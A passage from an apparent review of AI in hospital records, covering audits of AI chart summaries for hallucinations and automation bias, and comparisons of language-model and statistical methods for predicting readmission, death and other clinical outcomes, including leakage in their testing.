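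Few of the reported errors would have been dangerous. Stanford's physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 drafts. They thought one draft could cause moderate harm, but two investigators who reviewed it found no risk. Some errors at other hospitals were more serious. A summary in San Diego described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe. One at NYU Langone wrongly stated that a patient was not taking an anticoagulant, which could lead a doctor to prescribe a second one.

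Duke also gave Scout to 213 staff between September and December 2025. They sent 6,641 requests, 54% of which were for a summary or a broad review of the record. About 70 people were using it each week by the end. Users rated only 4.2% of the answers, and 62.5% of those ratings were a 4 or 5 out of 5.

Radiologists may benefit too, because they often need a patient's history before they read a scan. *AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November that summaries reduced radiologists' review time by 17% without making their diagnoses less accurate. The article does not name the study, the model or the number of patients, so the figure should carry little weight until the original evidence is available.

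### An audit of 706 Epic summaries

The least favourable evidence comes from a study that Bodanki and colleagues posted on medRxiv at the end of August 2026. They examined Epic IP Insights in a seven-hospital system. This tool is probably the same as Inpatient Insights, which AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes as an Epic tool that summarises a hospital patient's record. The figures below come from Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

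| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries examined | 706, from 445 encounters |
| Available notes used, on average | 5.8% |
| Claims marked as hallucinations | 11.79% of 40,452 |
| Regenerated pairs with identical wording | 32.7% of 385 |
| Regenerated pairs with the same meaning | 37.9% of 385 |
| Clinicians who found the tool easy to use | 97.8% |
| Clinicians who used it frequently | 46.1% |
| Clinicians who expected it to make work more efficient | 45.3% |

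Yesil Science assumes that the tool ignored about 94% of each record, but does not explain how the researchers calculated the 5.8%. The assumption is correct if 5.8% is the share of notes that the model received. If it is the share that the summary cited, the model may have processed many more notes and left them out because they added nothing useful.

A low share is sometimes acceptable because so much of a record is repeated. For Mrs A, 5.8% of 400 notes would be 23. The latest 23 would probably list her apixaban and current creatinine, but might well omit her 2021 bleed and benign biopsy. The same percentage would be much less worrying if the tool had searched all 400 notes and picked the most relevant 23.

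The hallucination rate comes from an automatic detector that split each summary into claims and checked them, much as VeriFact does. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. Those 671 had an average of 60 claims each, of which the detector marked about seven as false.

In the five test summaries, the detector's results matched the physicians' judgements on all but nine of 295 claims (96.95%). If mismatches were equally common in the other summaries, the true error rate would range from 11.79 − 3.05 = 8.7%, if all of them were false alarms, to 11.79 + 3.05 = 14.8%, if all of them were missed errors.

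The range of 9% to 15% is too narrow because it relies on only five summaries to measure the detector's accuracy. If claims in the same summary again have a correlation of 0.05, the 295 claims provide about as much information as 76 independent ones. The detector's true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%, and the hallucination rate could be between about 2% and 22%.

A detector can agree with people on almost every claim and still give mostly false warnings, as happened at Duke. GPT-4.1 checked 187 claims from five of Scout's outputs and marked 17 as unsupported. Human reviewers found that the record supported 11 of the 17, often in a note that Scout had cited and GPT-4.1 had overlooked. GPT-4.1 was therefore right about 94% of the claims even though 65% of its warnings were false. If the same share of warnings from Bodanki and colleagues' detector were false, their rate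 of 11.79% would fall to about 4%. Their own test suggests that the detector was more reliable than that, but the test included too few summaries to rule it out.

Even if 4% of claims were false, a typical summary of 60 claims would contain two or three false ones. That is too many for a doctor to rely on the text without checking it, though the danger depends on which claims are false.

The tool was also inconsistent. When it summarised a patient's record a second time, the meaning differed in about 62% of pairs. Many of these differences may be small. Only 5.2% of pairs had different wording but the same meaning, so almost any change in wording seems to have counted as a change in meaning. Some patients may also have had new notes by the time of the second summary. Still, two doctors who open Mrs A's record on the same day could receive different accounts of her history, and one account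 might leave out the bleed. A hospital that tests a tool should generate several summaries per patient and check how often the important facts change.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces and overlook its mistakes. Most hospitals rely mainly on doctors' review to catch errors in AI summaries, and this bias could cause doctors to miss them.

The editing test at NYU Langone can't show whether residents overlooked more errors in AI text than they would have in a colleague's, although it is often taken as evidence of automation bias. The lead researcher, William Small, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that AI text can lead clinicians to believe it is correct. Residents changed less of the AI drafts, and attendings then found more errors in them. But the attendings rated only the edited versions,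 and the AI drafts may have had more errors to start with.

The residents also didn't know which texts came from AI, although some may have guessed from the style. If they trusted the AI drafts too much, it was probably because the writing was fluent rather than because they had faith in the technology. Labelling the drafts "written by AI" might then do little good. The three-minute limit probably mattered as well, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that it may have increased the number of errors.

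Surveys give more direct evidence that some clinicians check too little. Five of the 22 participants in NYU Langone's outpatient pilot said they sometimes skipped the full notes because they had read the summary. In Bodanki and colleagues' study, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the summary with little verification, even though the detector had marked nearly one claim in eight as false. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* that doctors also missed some errors when reviewing discharge papers from emergency departments.

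Duke's trial suggests the opposite. Participants' work was at least about as accurate with Scout as without it, and they felt less sure of their performance with it. People who distrust a tool are more likely to check its output. But the participants were told to check, had links to every source and had an expert grading their work. The trial therefore shows that clinicians can verify AI answers and still save time, but it doesn't show whether they usually do.

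Checking every claim in a summary would take too long. Clinicians in the VeriFact study needed 2.4 minutes per label, and at that rate a summary with 60 claims would take 2.4 hours. Links to the sources make each check much faster, and NYU Langone has added them since its test. No published result shows whether these links reduce the number of errors that doctors miss.

A better experiment would plant known errors in some drafts. Researchers could replace "apixaban" with "warfarin" in a summary like Mrs A's, tell one group of doctors that an AI drafted it and another that a colleague did, and count how many in each group correct the error. Repeating the test with and without source links would show whether the links help doctors catch it.

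### Why the results differ

Published error rates range from 2% to more than 40%, but they don't measure the same thing. Stanford's physicians reported hallucinations in 2% of summaries. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and omissions in 47%. Stanford used a newer model, but its physicians were also giving optional feedback during a working day, while the emergency reviewers were looking for errors.

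The figures also use different units. The 11.79% from Bodanki and colleagues is a share of claims. If errors were spread evenly over summaries of 60 claims, nearly every summary would contain at least one.

Several other choices affect the results:

| Choice | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| One stay or many years | A short stay fits in one prompt; a long record forces the tool to leave notes out |
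| Draft or finished text | A raw draft shows the model's errors; an edited one also shows what the doctor missed |
| Reviewers with or without the record | Without it, they can't recognise a plausible false statement |
| Quality of the doctors' summaries | The same AI text looks better beside hurried work |
| Who reviews | Doctors who write discharge summaries may want different facts from the GPs who receive them |

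Reviewers who see only the record may also be unfair to doctors who have spoken to the patient, as in the emergency study by Golchini and colleagues.

The favourable and unfavourable results can therefore both be right. For a stay of a few days, an AI draft is now about as good as a typical doctor's summary, and better than some. For a long record, the evidence is thinner and more worrying, because tools have often worked from a small part of the notes. The models tested were also well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on the same text, but they would still miss a bleed if the software left it out of the text they were given.

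### What no study has measured

None of these studies measured whether AI summaries harm or help patients. The harm scores are reviewers' guesses about what an error could do if nobody noticed it. To measure actual harm, researchers would have to follow patients after they leave hospital and count wrong prescriptions, missed appointments, return visits and deaths.

A study comparing the harm from AI summaries and doctors' summaries would have to be large because serious harm from a summary is probably rare. Suppose doctors' summaries seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000 and AI summaries seriously harm 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group. Stanford's pilot covered 384 discharges. NYU Langone has planned a randomised trial in which only some clinicians would have the tool, but its stated aims are to measure the quality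 of notes and the time spent on them.

Researchers also know little about how well the summaries work for the people who receive them. Hospital doctors did most of the rating, and the London team has yet to test whether GPs find the AI versions useful. Mrs A's GP can't easily check her discharge summary against the hospital's notes, so the GP is less likely than the hospital doctor to notice an error.

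The pilots were also short. Stanford's lasted ten weeks, and NYU Langone compared the three months before its outpatient launch with the three months after. Doctors may check summaries less as they get used to a tool that is usually right, or more after it has misled them. No one has followed an AI error through a real record to see how often later notes copy it. If one of Mrs A's discharge summaries wrongly listed lung cancer as a past illness, the next tool to read her record would find that diagnosis in a document that a doctor had signed.

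## Predicting outcomes from a record

Before discharging patients, a hospital may want to know how likely each one is to return within 30 days, so that a nurse can phone those at highest risk. A general language model can estimate this risk in seconds. A statistical model fitted to the hospital's own past patients takes longer to set up but is often more accurate on coded data.

### Setting up a prediction task

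Every prediction task has a population, a prediction time, an outcome and a time horizon. The table gives these for Mrs A's forecast and for two published tests. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, studied emergency patients in New York and Nashville. *Traj-CoA* (2025) describes a system that predicts lung cancer.

| | Mrs A | Liu and colleagues | *Traj-CoA* |
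|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults going home from a ward | Adults going home from an emergency department | Patients having a scan that shows the lungs |
| Prediction time | Discharge | Discharge | The scan |
| Outcome | Return to hospital | Return that leads to admission | Diagnosis of lung cancer |
| Horizon | 30 days | 9 days | 1 year |

These choices affect what the forecast means. If Mrs A goes to a different hospital next time, her record here will show no return, so the forecast covers only returns to this hospital. In the lung cancer test, the researchers chose about ten patients without cancer for each patient with it. A risk figure based on that mix would be too high for a clinic where cancer is rarer.

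### Ranking, warnings and probabilities

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher forecast than one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC in the comparison of record formats is the same measure.

Suppose a model forecasts the risk of returning to hospital for five discharged patients as 30%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the patients at 30% and 15% return. Pairing each patient who returned with each of the three who did not gives six pairs. The patient who returned has the higher forecast in five of the six, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

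F1 applies to yes-or-no answers and gives no credit for a correct "no":

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of patients the model correctly flagged, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of patients it missed. If the hospital flags everyone above 12%, it finds both patients who return and raises one false alarm, which gives an F1 of 4/5, or 0.8.

Calibration is how closely forecasts match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% chance of returning do return. Doubling all five forecasts would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order stays the same. The Brier score, which depends on both ranking and calibration, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with a return counted as 1 and no return as 0. A lower score is better.

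### High accuracy on a rare disease

Kruse and colleagues asked small open models to predict six diagnoses from EHRSHOT records, including coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten that damages the gut. Only 3.46% of the patients had coeliac disease. Qwen2.5 7B was right for 96.05% of patients, but its F1 score was zero because it correctly identified none of those who had the disease. The table shows these percentages as numbers of patients out of 1,000.

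| Per 1,000 patients | Qwen2.5 7B | Answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with coeliac disease found | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| False alarms | About 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.05% | 96.54% |
| F1 | 0 | 0 |

The model was slightly less accurate than a rule that ignores the record. The same happened with lupus, another rare disease. Searching the record for relevant passages beforehand raised Qwen's F1 for coeliac disease to only 9.52 out of 100.

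Accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order. For heart attacks, Qwen was right for 62.72% of patients and Mistral 7B for 52.84%. But Qwen rarely answered "yes", so its F1 was 2.58, compared with 33.45 for Mistral.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as the outcome gets rarer. Hegselmann and colleagues report that only 94 of the 7,129 cases in EHRSHOT's full coeliac task are positive, so answering "no" every time would be 98.7% accurate.

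Both models in this test produced only yes-or-no predictions. A probability is more useful because the hospital can then decide how high the risk has to be before a nurse calls.

### Asking a general model for a probability

The quickest method needs no training:

1. A program cuts off the record at the prediction time and converts it to text.
2. The prompt names the outcome and the time horizon and asks for a probability.
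3. The prompt may also include a few past patients with their outcomes.
4. The program reads the figure from the reply, or calculates it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no".

If a model is asked whether a patient will have an outcome and gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" a probability of 0.24, the forecast is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24), or 20%. The method doesn't ensure that 20 in 100 patients with this forecast will have the outcome.

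*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The two tasks were to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt, a hospital in Nashville, would go home within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient in MIMIC-IV would go to intensive care within 24 hours. The table gives the AUROC.

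| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with five similar patients | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going home | 0.537 | 0.629 | 0.638 | 0.847 |
| Intensive care | 0.517 | 0.602 | 0.610 | 0.894 |

The trees were also much better calibrated. On the intensive care task their Brier score was 0.042, against 0.219 for GPT-4. But a good Brier score on a rare outcome can be as misleading as high accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 0.06 despite ranking patients almost at random, probably because it gave most of them a low risk and few went to intensive care.

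The prompts contained short lists of values and no notes. Most of the values in the Vanderbilt task came from logs of staff activity in the record system, which gave the trees an advantage. They could learn from past patients how those logs relate to going home, while GPT-4 had little general knowledge to apply. The results are good evidence against using GPT-4 on such data without further training, but weak evidence about newer models or about predictions from notes.

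*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. In predicting death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 reached 0.898. The best of the older text models, which the researchers had trained for the task, reached 0.880.

On structured data, training still made a large difference. These are results for death in hospital on MIMIC-IV:

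| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| AdaCare, a neural network for patient records, with all the training data | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 0.860 |
| GPT-5 | 0.813 |
| AdaCare, with ten training examples | 0.800 |

GPT-4o's score was 0.762 before the researchers added examples, so a test that uses only one prompt can badly underrate a model.

General models have the clearest advantage when there are few past patients to learn from. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) used data on sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia released after the models' training data ended. With fewer than 50 training patients, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did better on average than conventional methods. The advantage depended on telling the model what the data described, which suggests that medical knowledge was making up for the shortage of training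 patients. Each patient had only 8 to 20 values. The researchers work for TinyPred, a company with an interest in small data sets.

The results can also differ between hospitals. Liu and colleagues had a model summarise how ill each emergency patient was, using notes and coded data, and then estimate the risk of a return admission. In New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.746 with three past patients of each kind in the prompt, compared with 0.723 for CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees. In Nashville, GPT-5 mini reached 0.789, compared with 0.799 for logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to coded data. Only 106 of the 10,000 Nashville visits led to a return admission, so the difference there could easily be due to chance.

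Even in New York, the language model, Gemini, flagged fewer of the 231 patients who came back than CatBoost did (164 versus 172) at the cut-offs the researchers used. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical claim that the record did not support.

### Longer prompts and mixed prompts

*Traj-CoA* tested whether a model can use up to five years of records to predict lung cancer. A quarter of the patients with cancer had records longer than 121,000 tokens, so the system splits each record by date into pieces of up to 8,000 tokens. MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, reads the pieces in order, updating a running summary and adding relevant events to a dated list. The model then receives the last summary and the list in a final prompt and rates the patient's risk from 1 to 10.

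| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One prompt of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.743 |
| One prompt of up to 64,000 tokens | 0.714 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.753 |
| Piece by piece, without the list of events | 0.748 |
| Piece by piece, with the list | 0.766 |
| XGBoost, trained on 12,266 past cases | 0.763 |

Doubling the length of the single prompt made the forecast worse, while reading the record in pieces let the system use more of it. However, only 28 of the 300 test patients had cancer, so each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1. The study shows that a language model with no training on the task can come close to a trained statistical model, but it doesn't establish which method in the table is best. XGBoost also had only diagnosis codes, while the language model had notes and scan reports.

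The list of events could harm Mrs A as well as help her. If the model added "lung cancer" to the list from one of the copied notes, the final prompt would include the false diagnosis as a dated event, but not the many pages of notes where a reader might find the benign biopsy.

Adding structured data to notes can also make a forecast worse. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 structured data, a discharge summary, or both in one prompt:

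| Input | Death in hospital | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.813 | 0.657 |
| Discharge summary | 0.976 | 0.863 |
| Both | 0.920 | 0.738 |

The column for death does not measure forecasting ability, because a discharge summary describes a stay that has ended and may record that the patient died. Predicting returns does require forecasting, and the extra data lowered GPT-5's AUROC on that task by almost 13 points on a 100-point scale. Structured data in list form worked best before the notes, while data written as sentences worked better after them. Even the best arrangements often did no better than the notes alone.

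A hospital that plans to join everything into one prompt should therefore first test the notes and the structured data separately. It should also be cautious about the high score for predicting returns, because five clinicians rated the best model's explanations for that forecast only 2.80 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, the lowest rating in the study.

### Fine-tuning on past patients

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from a particular task. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, turned the notes from 702 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III into 6,900 examples:

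1. They put each patient's notes in order and picked a random moment before discharge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash used only the earlier notes to write questions, such as whether the patient would need dialysis during the stay.
3. Gemini then used the later notes to answer each question yes or no.
4. The model in training, gpt-oss-120b, received the earlier notes and a question, and made four attempts at a forecast.
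5. A formula scored each attempt, and the training made the better attempts more likely in future.

If p is the forecast probability, the score is log(p) when the event happens and log(1 − p) when it does not. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores −0.22, 20% scores −1.61 and 1% scores −4.61. Confident mistakes get the lowest scores, so the best strategy is to give honest probabilities. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original model unchanged.

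| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.699 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.799 | 0.040 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| The same 24.8% forecast every time | 0.500 | – | 0.200 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. Before training, gpt-oss-120b ranked patients fairly well, but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast. Training corrected most of the miscalibration.

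The model tied with GPT-5. The 500 test questions came from only about 50 admissions, too few to separate 0.799 from 0.795. The comparison also included no simple statistical model, and Gemini supplied all the answers, so an event missing from the later notes could count as not having happened. All three researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software for the training. The model received at most the latest 16,000 tokens, which would cover about 26 of Mrs A's 400 notes.

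In *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, Wei, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned language model with a statistical model. They trained Llama 3.1 on records from Tanzania's national HIV programme, then tested it on other patients in the same region and in a second region. One of the outcomes it predicted was loss to follow-up, defined as a gap in care of at least 28 days.

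| Model | Loss to follow-up, same region | Loss to follow-up, second region | Viral suppression, same region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Fine-tuning turned a model that was barely better than guessing into the best predictor of loss to follow-up. Fine-tuning gave no advantage in predicting whether treatment would suppress the virus. One possible reason is that the text included summaries of missed and delayed appointments, which are closely related to leaving care but less so to viral suppression. If so, adding counts of missed appointments to the statistical model might bring its predictions of loss to follow-up closer to the fine-tuned model's.

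Fine-tuned models can also answer open questions about a patient's future. In *Future Querying*, Willems, Butterworth and colleagues (2026) built 164,911 questions from the discharge summaries and scan reports of 9,733 MIMIC-IV patients. A model wrote each question from a later document in the patient's record, and the model being tested was given only earlier documents. The researchers discarded questions whose answers were obvious from the history.

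Without fine-tuning, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 got more than half of the questions right, and both did so narrowly. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of three small open models by 12 to 22 percentage points, to between 43% and 46%. Before fine-tuning, two medical models did worse than general ones, so a medical model won't necessarily forecast better.

These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how good any model is. Many outcomes are impossible to predict, and no clinician answered the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the questions and marked the answers. The answers also didn't include probabilities, which a hospital would need to decide which patients to call.

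### Embedding the record and fitting a classifier

Another method uses the language model only to convert the record into numbers:

1. A program writes the record as text and adds an instruction that names the outcome.
2. A language model turns the text into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that retrieval programs use.
3. Logistic regression learns from past patients how much weight to give each number.
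4. For a new patient, the program repeats the first two steps and applies the weights.

If x is the embedding, w is the list of weights and b is a constant, the forecast is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The sum w · x + b can be any number, and the formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the weights and the constant need training, which takes far less computing than fine-tuning a language model.

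Hegselmann and colleagues compared this method with an EHR foundation model, which learns from the coded events in many patients' records rather than from general text. The figures below come from the May 2025 version of their study, which limited each record to 4,096 tokens. The embeddings came from the open model GTE-Qwen2-7B. The EHR model was CLMBR-T-Base, which Stanford researchers had trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. The trees used counts of each patient's codes.

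| Tasks | Embedding | EHR model | Both together | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, readmission, intensive care | 0.771 | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.774 |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 0.865 | 0.832 | 0.886 | 0.728 |
| New diagnoses | 0.716 | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.656 |
| Average on EHRSHOT | 0.755 | 0.769 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| Average on UK Biobank | 0.736 | 0.709 | – | 0.690 |

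Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For new diagnoses, the trees did about as well as either of the larger models. The embedding's biggest lead was on laboratory results, but that lead depended on a list of recent measurements at the top of the text. Without the list, the embedding's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.714, below that of the trees. A simple model with the same recent values as inputs might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not include one.

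The test used 387,464 volunteers from UK Biobank, a British research collection. The EHR model lost its lead there because its vocabulary lacked many British codes. The embedding model needed only the name of each code. Embeddings are therefore attractive to a hospital that codes differently from the large American centres or can't train its own EHR model.

The embedding's advantage over the trees was largest with a moderate number of training patients and shrank as the number grew. Combining the embedding with the EHR model gave the best average result, which suggests that each captured information that the other did not.

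### Training a model on event sequences

*Context Clues* builds an EHR foundation model by first turning each event into a single token. A diagnosis has its own token, while a laboratory test has ten, one for each tenth of the range of results. Two high creatinine values, such as 1.9 and 2.4 mg/dL, could therefore become the same token. The model then learns to predict the next event in the records of 2.5 million patients, as a language model learns to predict the next word. To forecast an outcome, the model turns the patient's events up to the prediction time into an embedding, and logistic regression converts that embedding into a risk.

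These models are small, with about 120 million parameters. Most earlier ones could take only 512 events, well under half of an average patient's record, so the researchers tested longer inputs on 14 EHRSHOT tasks. Mamba, a design that processes long sequences efficiently, reached an average AUROC of 0.807 with 16,000 events, compared with 0.777 for the previous best model, CLMBR-T-Base, with 512. Part of that gain may come from Mamba's design rather than the longer input. Longer inputs also did not help every model. Hyena, another design for long sequences, got sharply worse beyond 4,000 events.

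The study also compared patients by how often their records repeated codes and by how irregular the gaps between events were. The table gives Mamba's Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Quarter of patients | Last 1,000 events | Last 16,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Least repetition | 0.0644 | 0.0605 |
| Most repetition | 0.0790 | 0.0746 |
| Most regular gaps | 0.0693 | 0.0641 |
| Most irregular gaps | 0.0764 | 0.0723 |

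The longer input helped every group, but differences between them remained. Repeated codes take up space in the input, and irregular gaps between events are hard to represent because two neighbouring tokens may record events a minute or a year apart. Adding special tokens for the passage of time made the forecasts slightly worse.

The poorer scores may come from how common the outcomes are rather than from repetition in the records. Sicker patients have more repetitive records and probably more of the outcomes. The Brier score, where higher is worse, tends to rise as an outcome becomes more common, until it affects half of patients, even if the model is equally good. Comparing patients with similar risks would separate the two explanations.

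Hegselmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that their embeddings worked best with only the last month of the record. The two results are compatible because text needs several tokens for each event, so older entries quickly fill a 4,096-token limit. The embedding model had also not been trained on patient timelines. The value of Mrs A's older history therefore depends on the method as well as the outcome being predicted.

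Larger models of this kind include Delphi-2M, which learned from the disease histories of UK Biobank participants, and CoMET, which Epic trained on records from hospitals that use its software.

### Simulating possible futures

A model that predicts the next event can simulate a patient's future. It predicts one event, adds it to the record and predicts the one after that. Suppose a program simulates Mrs A's next 30 days 100 times, with some randomness in each run, and she returns to hospital in 20 of them. Her forecast risk of returning within 30 days is then 20%. The same runs could show how often her creatinine rises above 2.5, without retraining the model.

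In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from a language model. It takes a MIMIC-IV patient's measurements, drugs, test results and notes as text, and predicts what staff will record in the next hour. It keeps the last 24 hours as text and compresses the full history into a small set of learned tokens, which reduces the input for an average history from 9,823 tokens to 1,414.

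The researchers compared these simulations with a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to predict each outcome directly:

| Forecast | Simulation | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients: admitted or not, accuracy | 68% | 74% |
| Intensive care: deaths within 24 hours that the model caught | 16% | 72% |
| Intensive care: survivors it correctly identified | 98% | 94% |
| Intensive care: discharged within 3 days or not, accuracy | 69% | 76% |

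The simulator missed five of every six deaths. Death is unlikely in any single hour, even for a very ill patient, so a simulation built one hour at a time can easily continue past it. The simulator also tended to discharge patients too late until the researchers added a countdown of the remaining hours. The test sets contained equal numbers of patients with and without each yes-or-no outcome, so the accuracy figures would differ on an ordinary ward.

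Simulation is more promising for measurements. Forecasts of vital signs and drug use lost accuracy only gradually over 24 hours. A hospital that cares about one outcome, especially a rare and serious one, should train a model to predict that outcome directly.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ greatly in what a hospital must have before it can start:

| Method | What it needs | Example of the cost |
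|---|---|---|
| Prompting a general model | No training data, or a few past patients | 17,632 tokens and 1.4 seconds per visit (Liu and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of examples with known outcomes | 68 to 210 hours for each pass through the hospital notes (Willems and colleagues) |
| Embedding with a classifier | Past patients with known outcomes | One run of a 7-billion-parameter model per record (Hegselmann and colleagues) |
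| EHR foundation model | Coded records of millions of patients, or a model that someone else has trained | Training on 2.5 million patients (*Context Clues*) |
| Simple tabular model | Usually hundreds or thousands of past patients with known outcomes | Under 3 minutes of training and about a millisecond per visit (Liu and colleagues) |

The most accurate version of the New York system used 17,632 tokens per visit, and would use about 1.8 billion a year at 100,000 visits. The paper's larger total of about 56,300 tokens combines four separate experiments. A hospital can avoid per-token fees by running an open model itself. Qwen3-8B, for example, processed all 100,000 New York visits in 69 to 92 hours on one graphics card, but its best AUROC was 0.713, below CatBoost's.

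Newer general models have closed much of the gap that Brown and colleagues found with GPT-4. They now outperform older text models on notes, and conventional methods when there are only a few dozen past patients to learn from. With plenty of coded data, models trained on local patients still match or outperform them in most of these tests. None of the studies included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may do better, especially on long records. But even a much stronger model can't determine how often patients like Mrs A return to a particular hospital without that hospital's data.

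A simple tabular model is a better choice than a language model when a hospital wants the same forecast for every patient, has thousands of past cases and stores the main predictors as codes or numbers. It takes little enough computing to update every hour, and staff can see which values it uses. Liu and colleagues recommend that each hospital fit such a model first and use its score to judge how much a language model could improve on it.

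The forecast of Mrs A's return within 30 days fits that description. A tabular model could use her age, her past admissions, her latest creatinine and its rise since 2023, and the code for her 2021 bleed. The notes that wrongly list lung cancer would not affect the forecast unless someone had also entered the diagnosis as a code. The model would also leave out a nurse's remark that she has nobody at home to help her, which might matter more than any of her test results. The hospital could have a language model extract a few facts from the notes, such as whether the patient lives alone, and add them to the table as columns. It could then measure whether they improve the forecast enough to justify the cost of extracting them.

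## Testing a prediction before it is used

A model that predicts hospital readmissions can score well on past records and still be useless on the ward. A reviewer should start with the tests whose failure would invalidate all the later ones.

| Test, in order | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the input from what staff could read at the prediction time | The score falls sharply |
| Count only forecasts made before doctors suspected the problem | The model ranks patients little better than guessing |
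| Compare forecast risks with observed rates | Far more or fewer than 20 in 100 patients with a 20% risk have the outcome |
| Count the false alarms | Staff don't have time to check them all |
| Repeat these tests at another hospital and in a later year | The ranking, the calibration or the best cut-off changes |
| Repeat them for each group of patients | One group has more missed cases or false alarms |
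| Run a trial | Patients do no better when staff act on the forecast |

### Information from the future

Leakage means that a model's input or training data contains information that would not be available in real use. Diagnosis codes are a common source, because hospital coders finalise them after the patient has gone home or died. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used only the codes from a hospital stay to predict death during that same stay. On MIMIC-IV, three simple models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that used many other parts of the record. Strong predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

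Even the code for a minor condition can leak information about the outcome being predicted. A minor eye injury was among one model's most useful codes, perhaps because doctors record such things mainly when a patient has nothing worse. Codes from earlier stays are safer. MIMIC's documentation warns against using a stay's codes to predict an outcome within that stay, but Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 studies predicting such outcomes did so.

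Notes leak when someone amends them later. Suppose researchers use Mrs A's old record to test a forecast of serious bleeding within 30 days. The prediction time is the end of a clinic visit on 1 June 2021, two days before she bled. The prompt includes the note from that visit:

> 2021-06-01 Clinic note. Feels well. Continue warfarin 5 mg daily. Addendum: admitted 3 June with bleeding from the gut, warfarin stopped.

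Suppose a doctor adds a sentence to a patient's note on 5 June, but the note keeps its original date. A test that selects notes by that date can show the model the new sentence even when the prediction is meant to be made before 5 June. The model then rates her as high risk, and the test counts this as a success. To prevent this, the program that selects the notes should use the time staff saved each version. If the database keeps only the final version, the researchers have to drop the whole note.

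*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how including test results before they are available affects models that predict emergency patients' diagnoses at admission. In MIMIC-IV, laboratory results reached the record a median of 1.2 hours after the blood draw, and scan reports a median of 1.8 hours after the scan. Removing results that had not arrived by admission changed the input for about a quarter of patients and lowered a fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.546 to 0.512.

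A note written before an outcome can still reveal it. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a small text model to predict which spine surgery patients would go home the day after surgery. Notes from the day of surgery contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". They identified the words that most influenced the model, masked those about discharge in the training notes and trained it again. Its probabilities became better calibrated, but its ranking of patients did not consistently improve.

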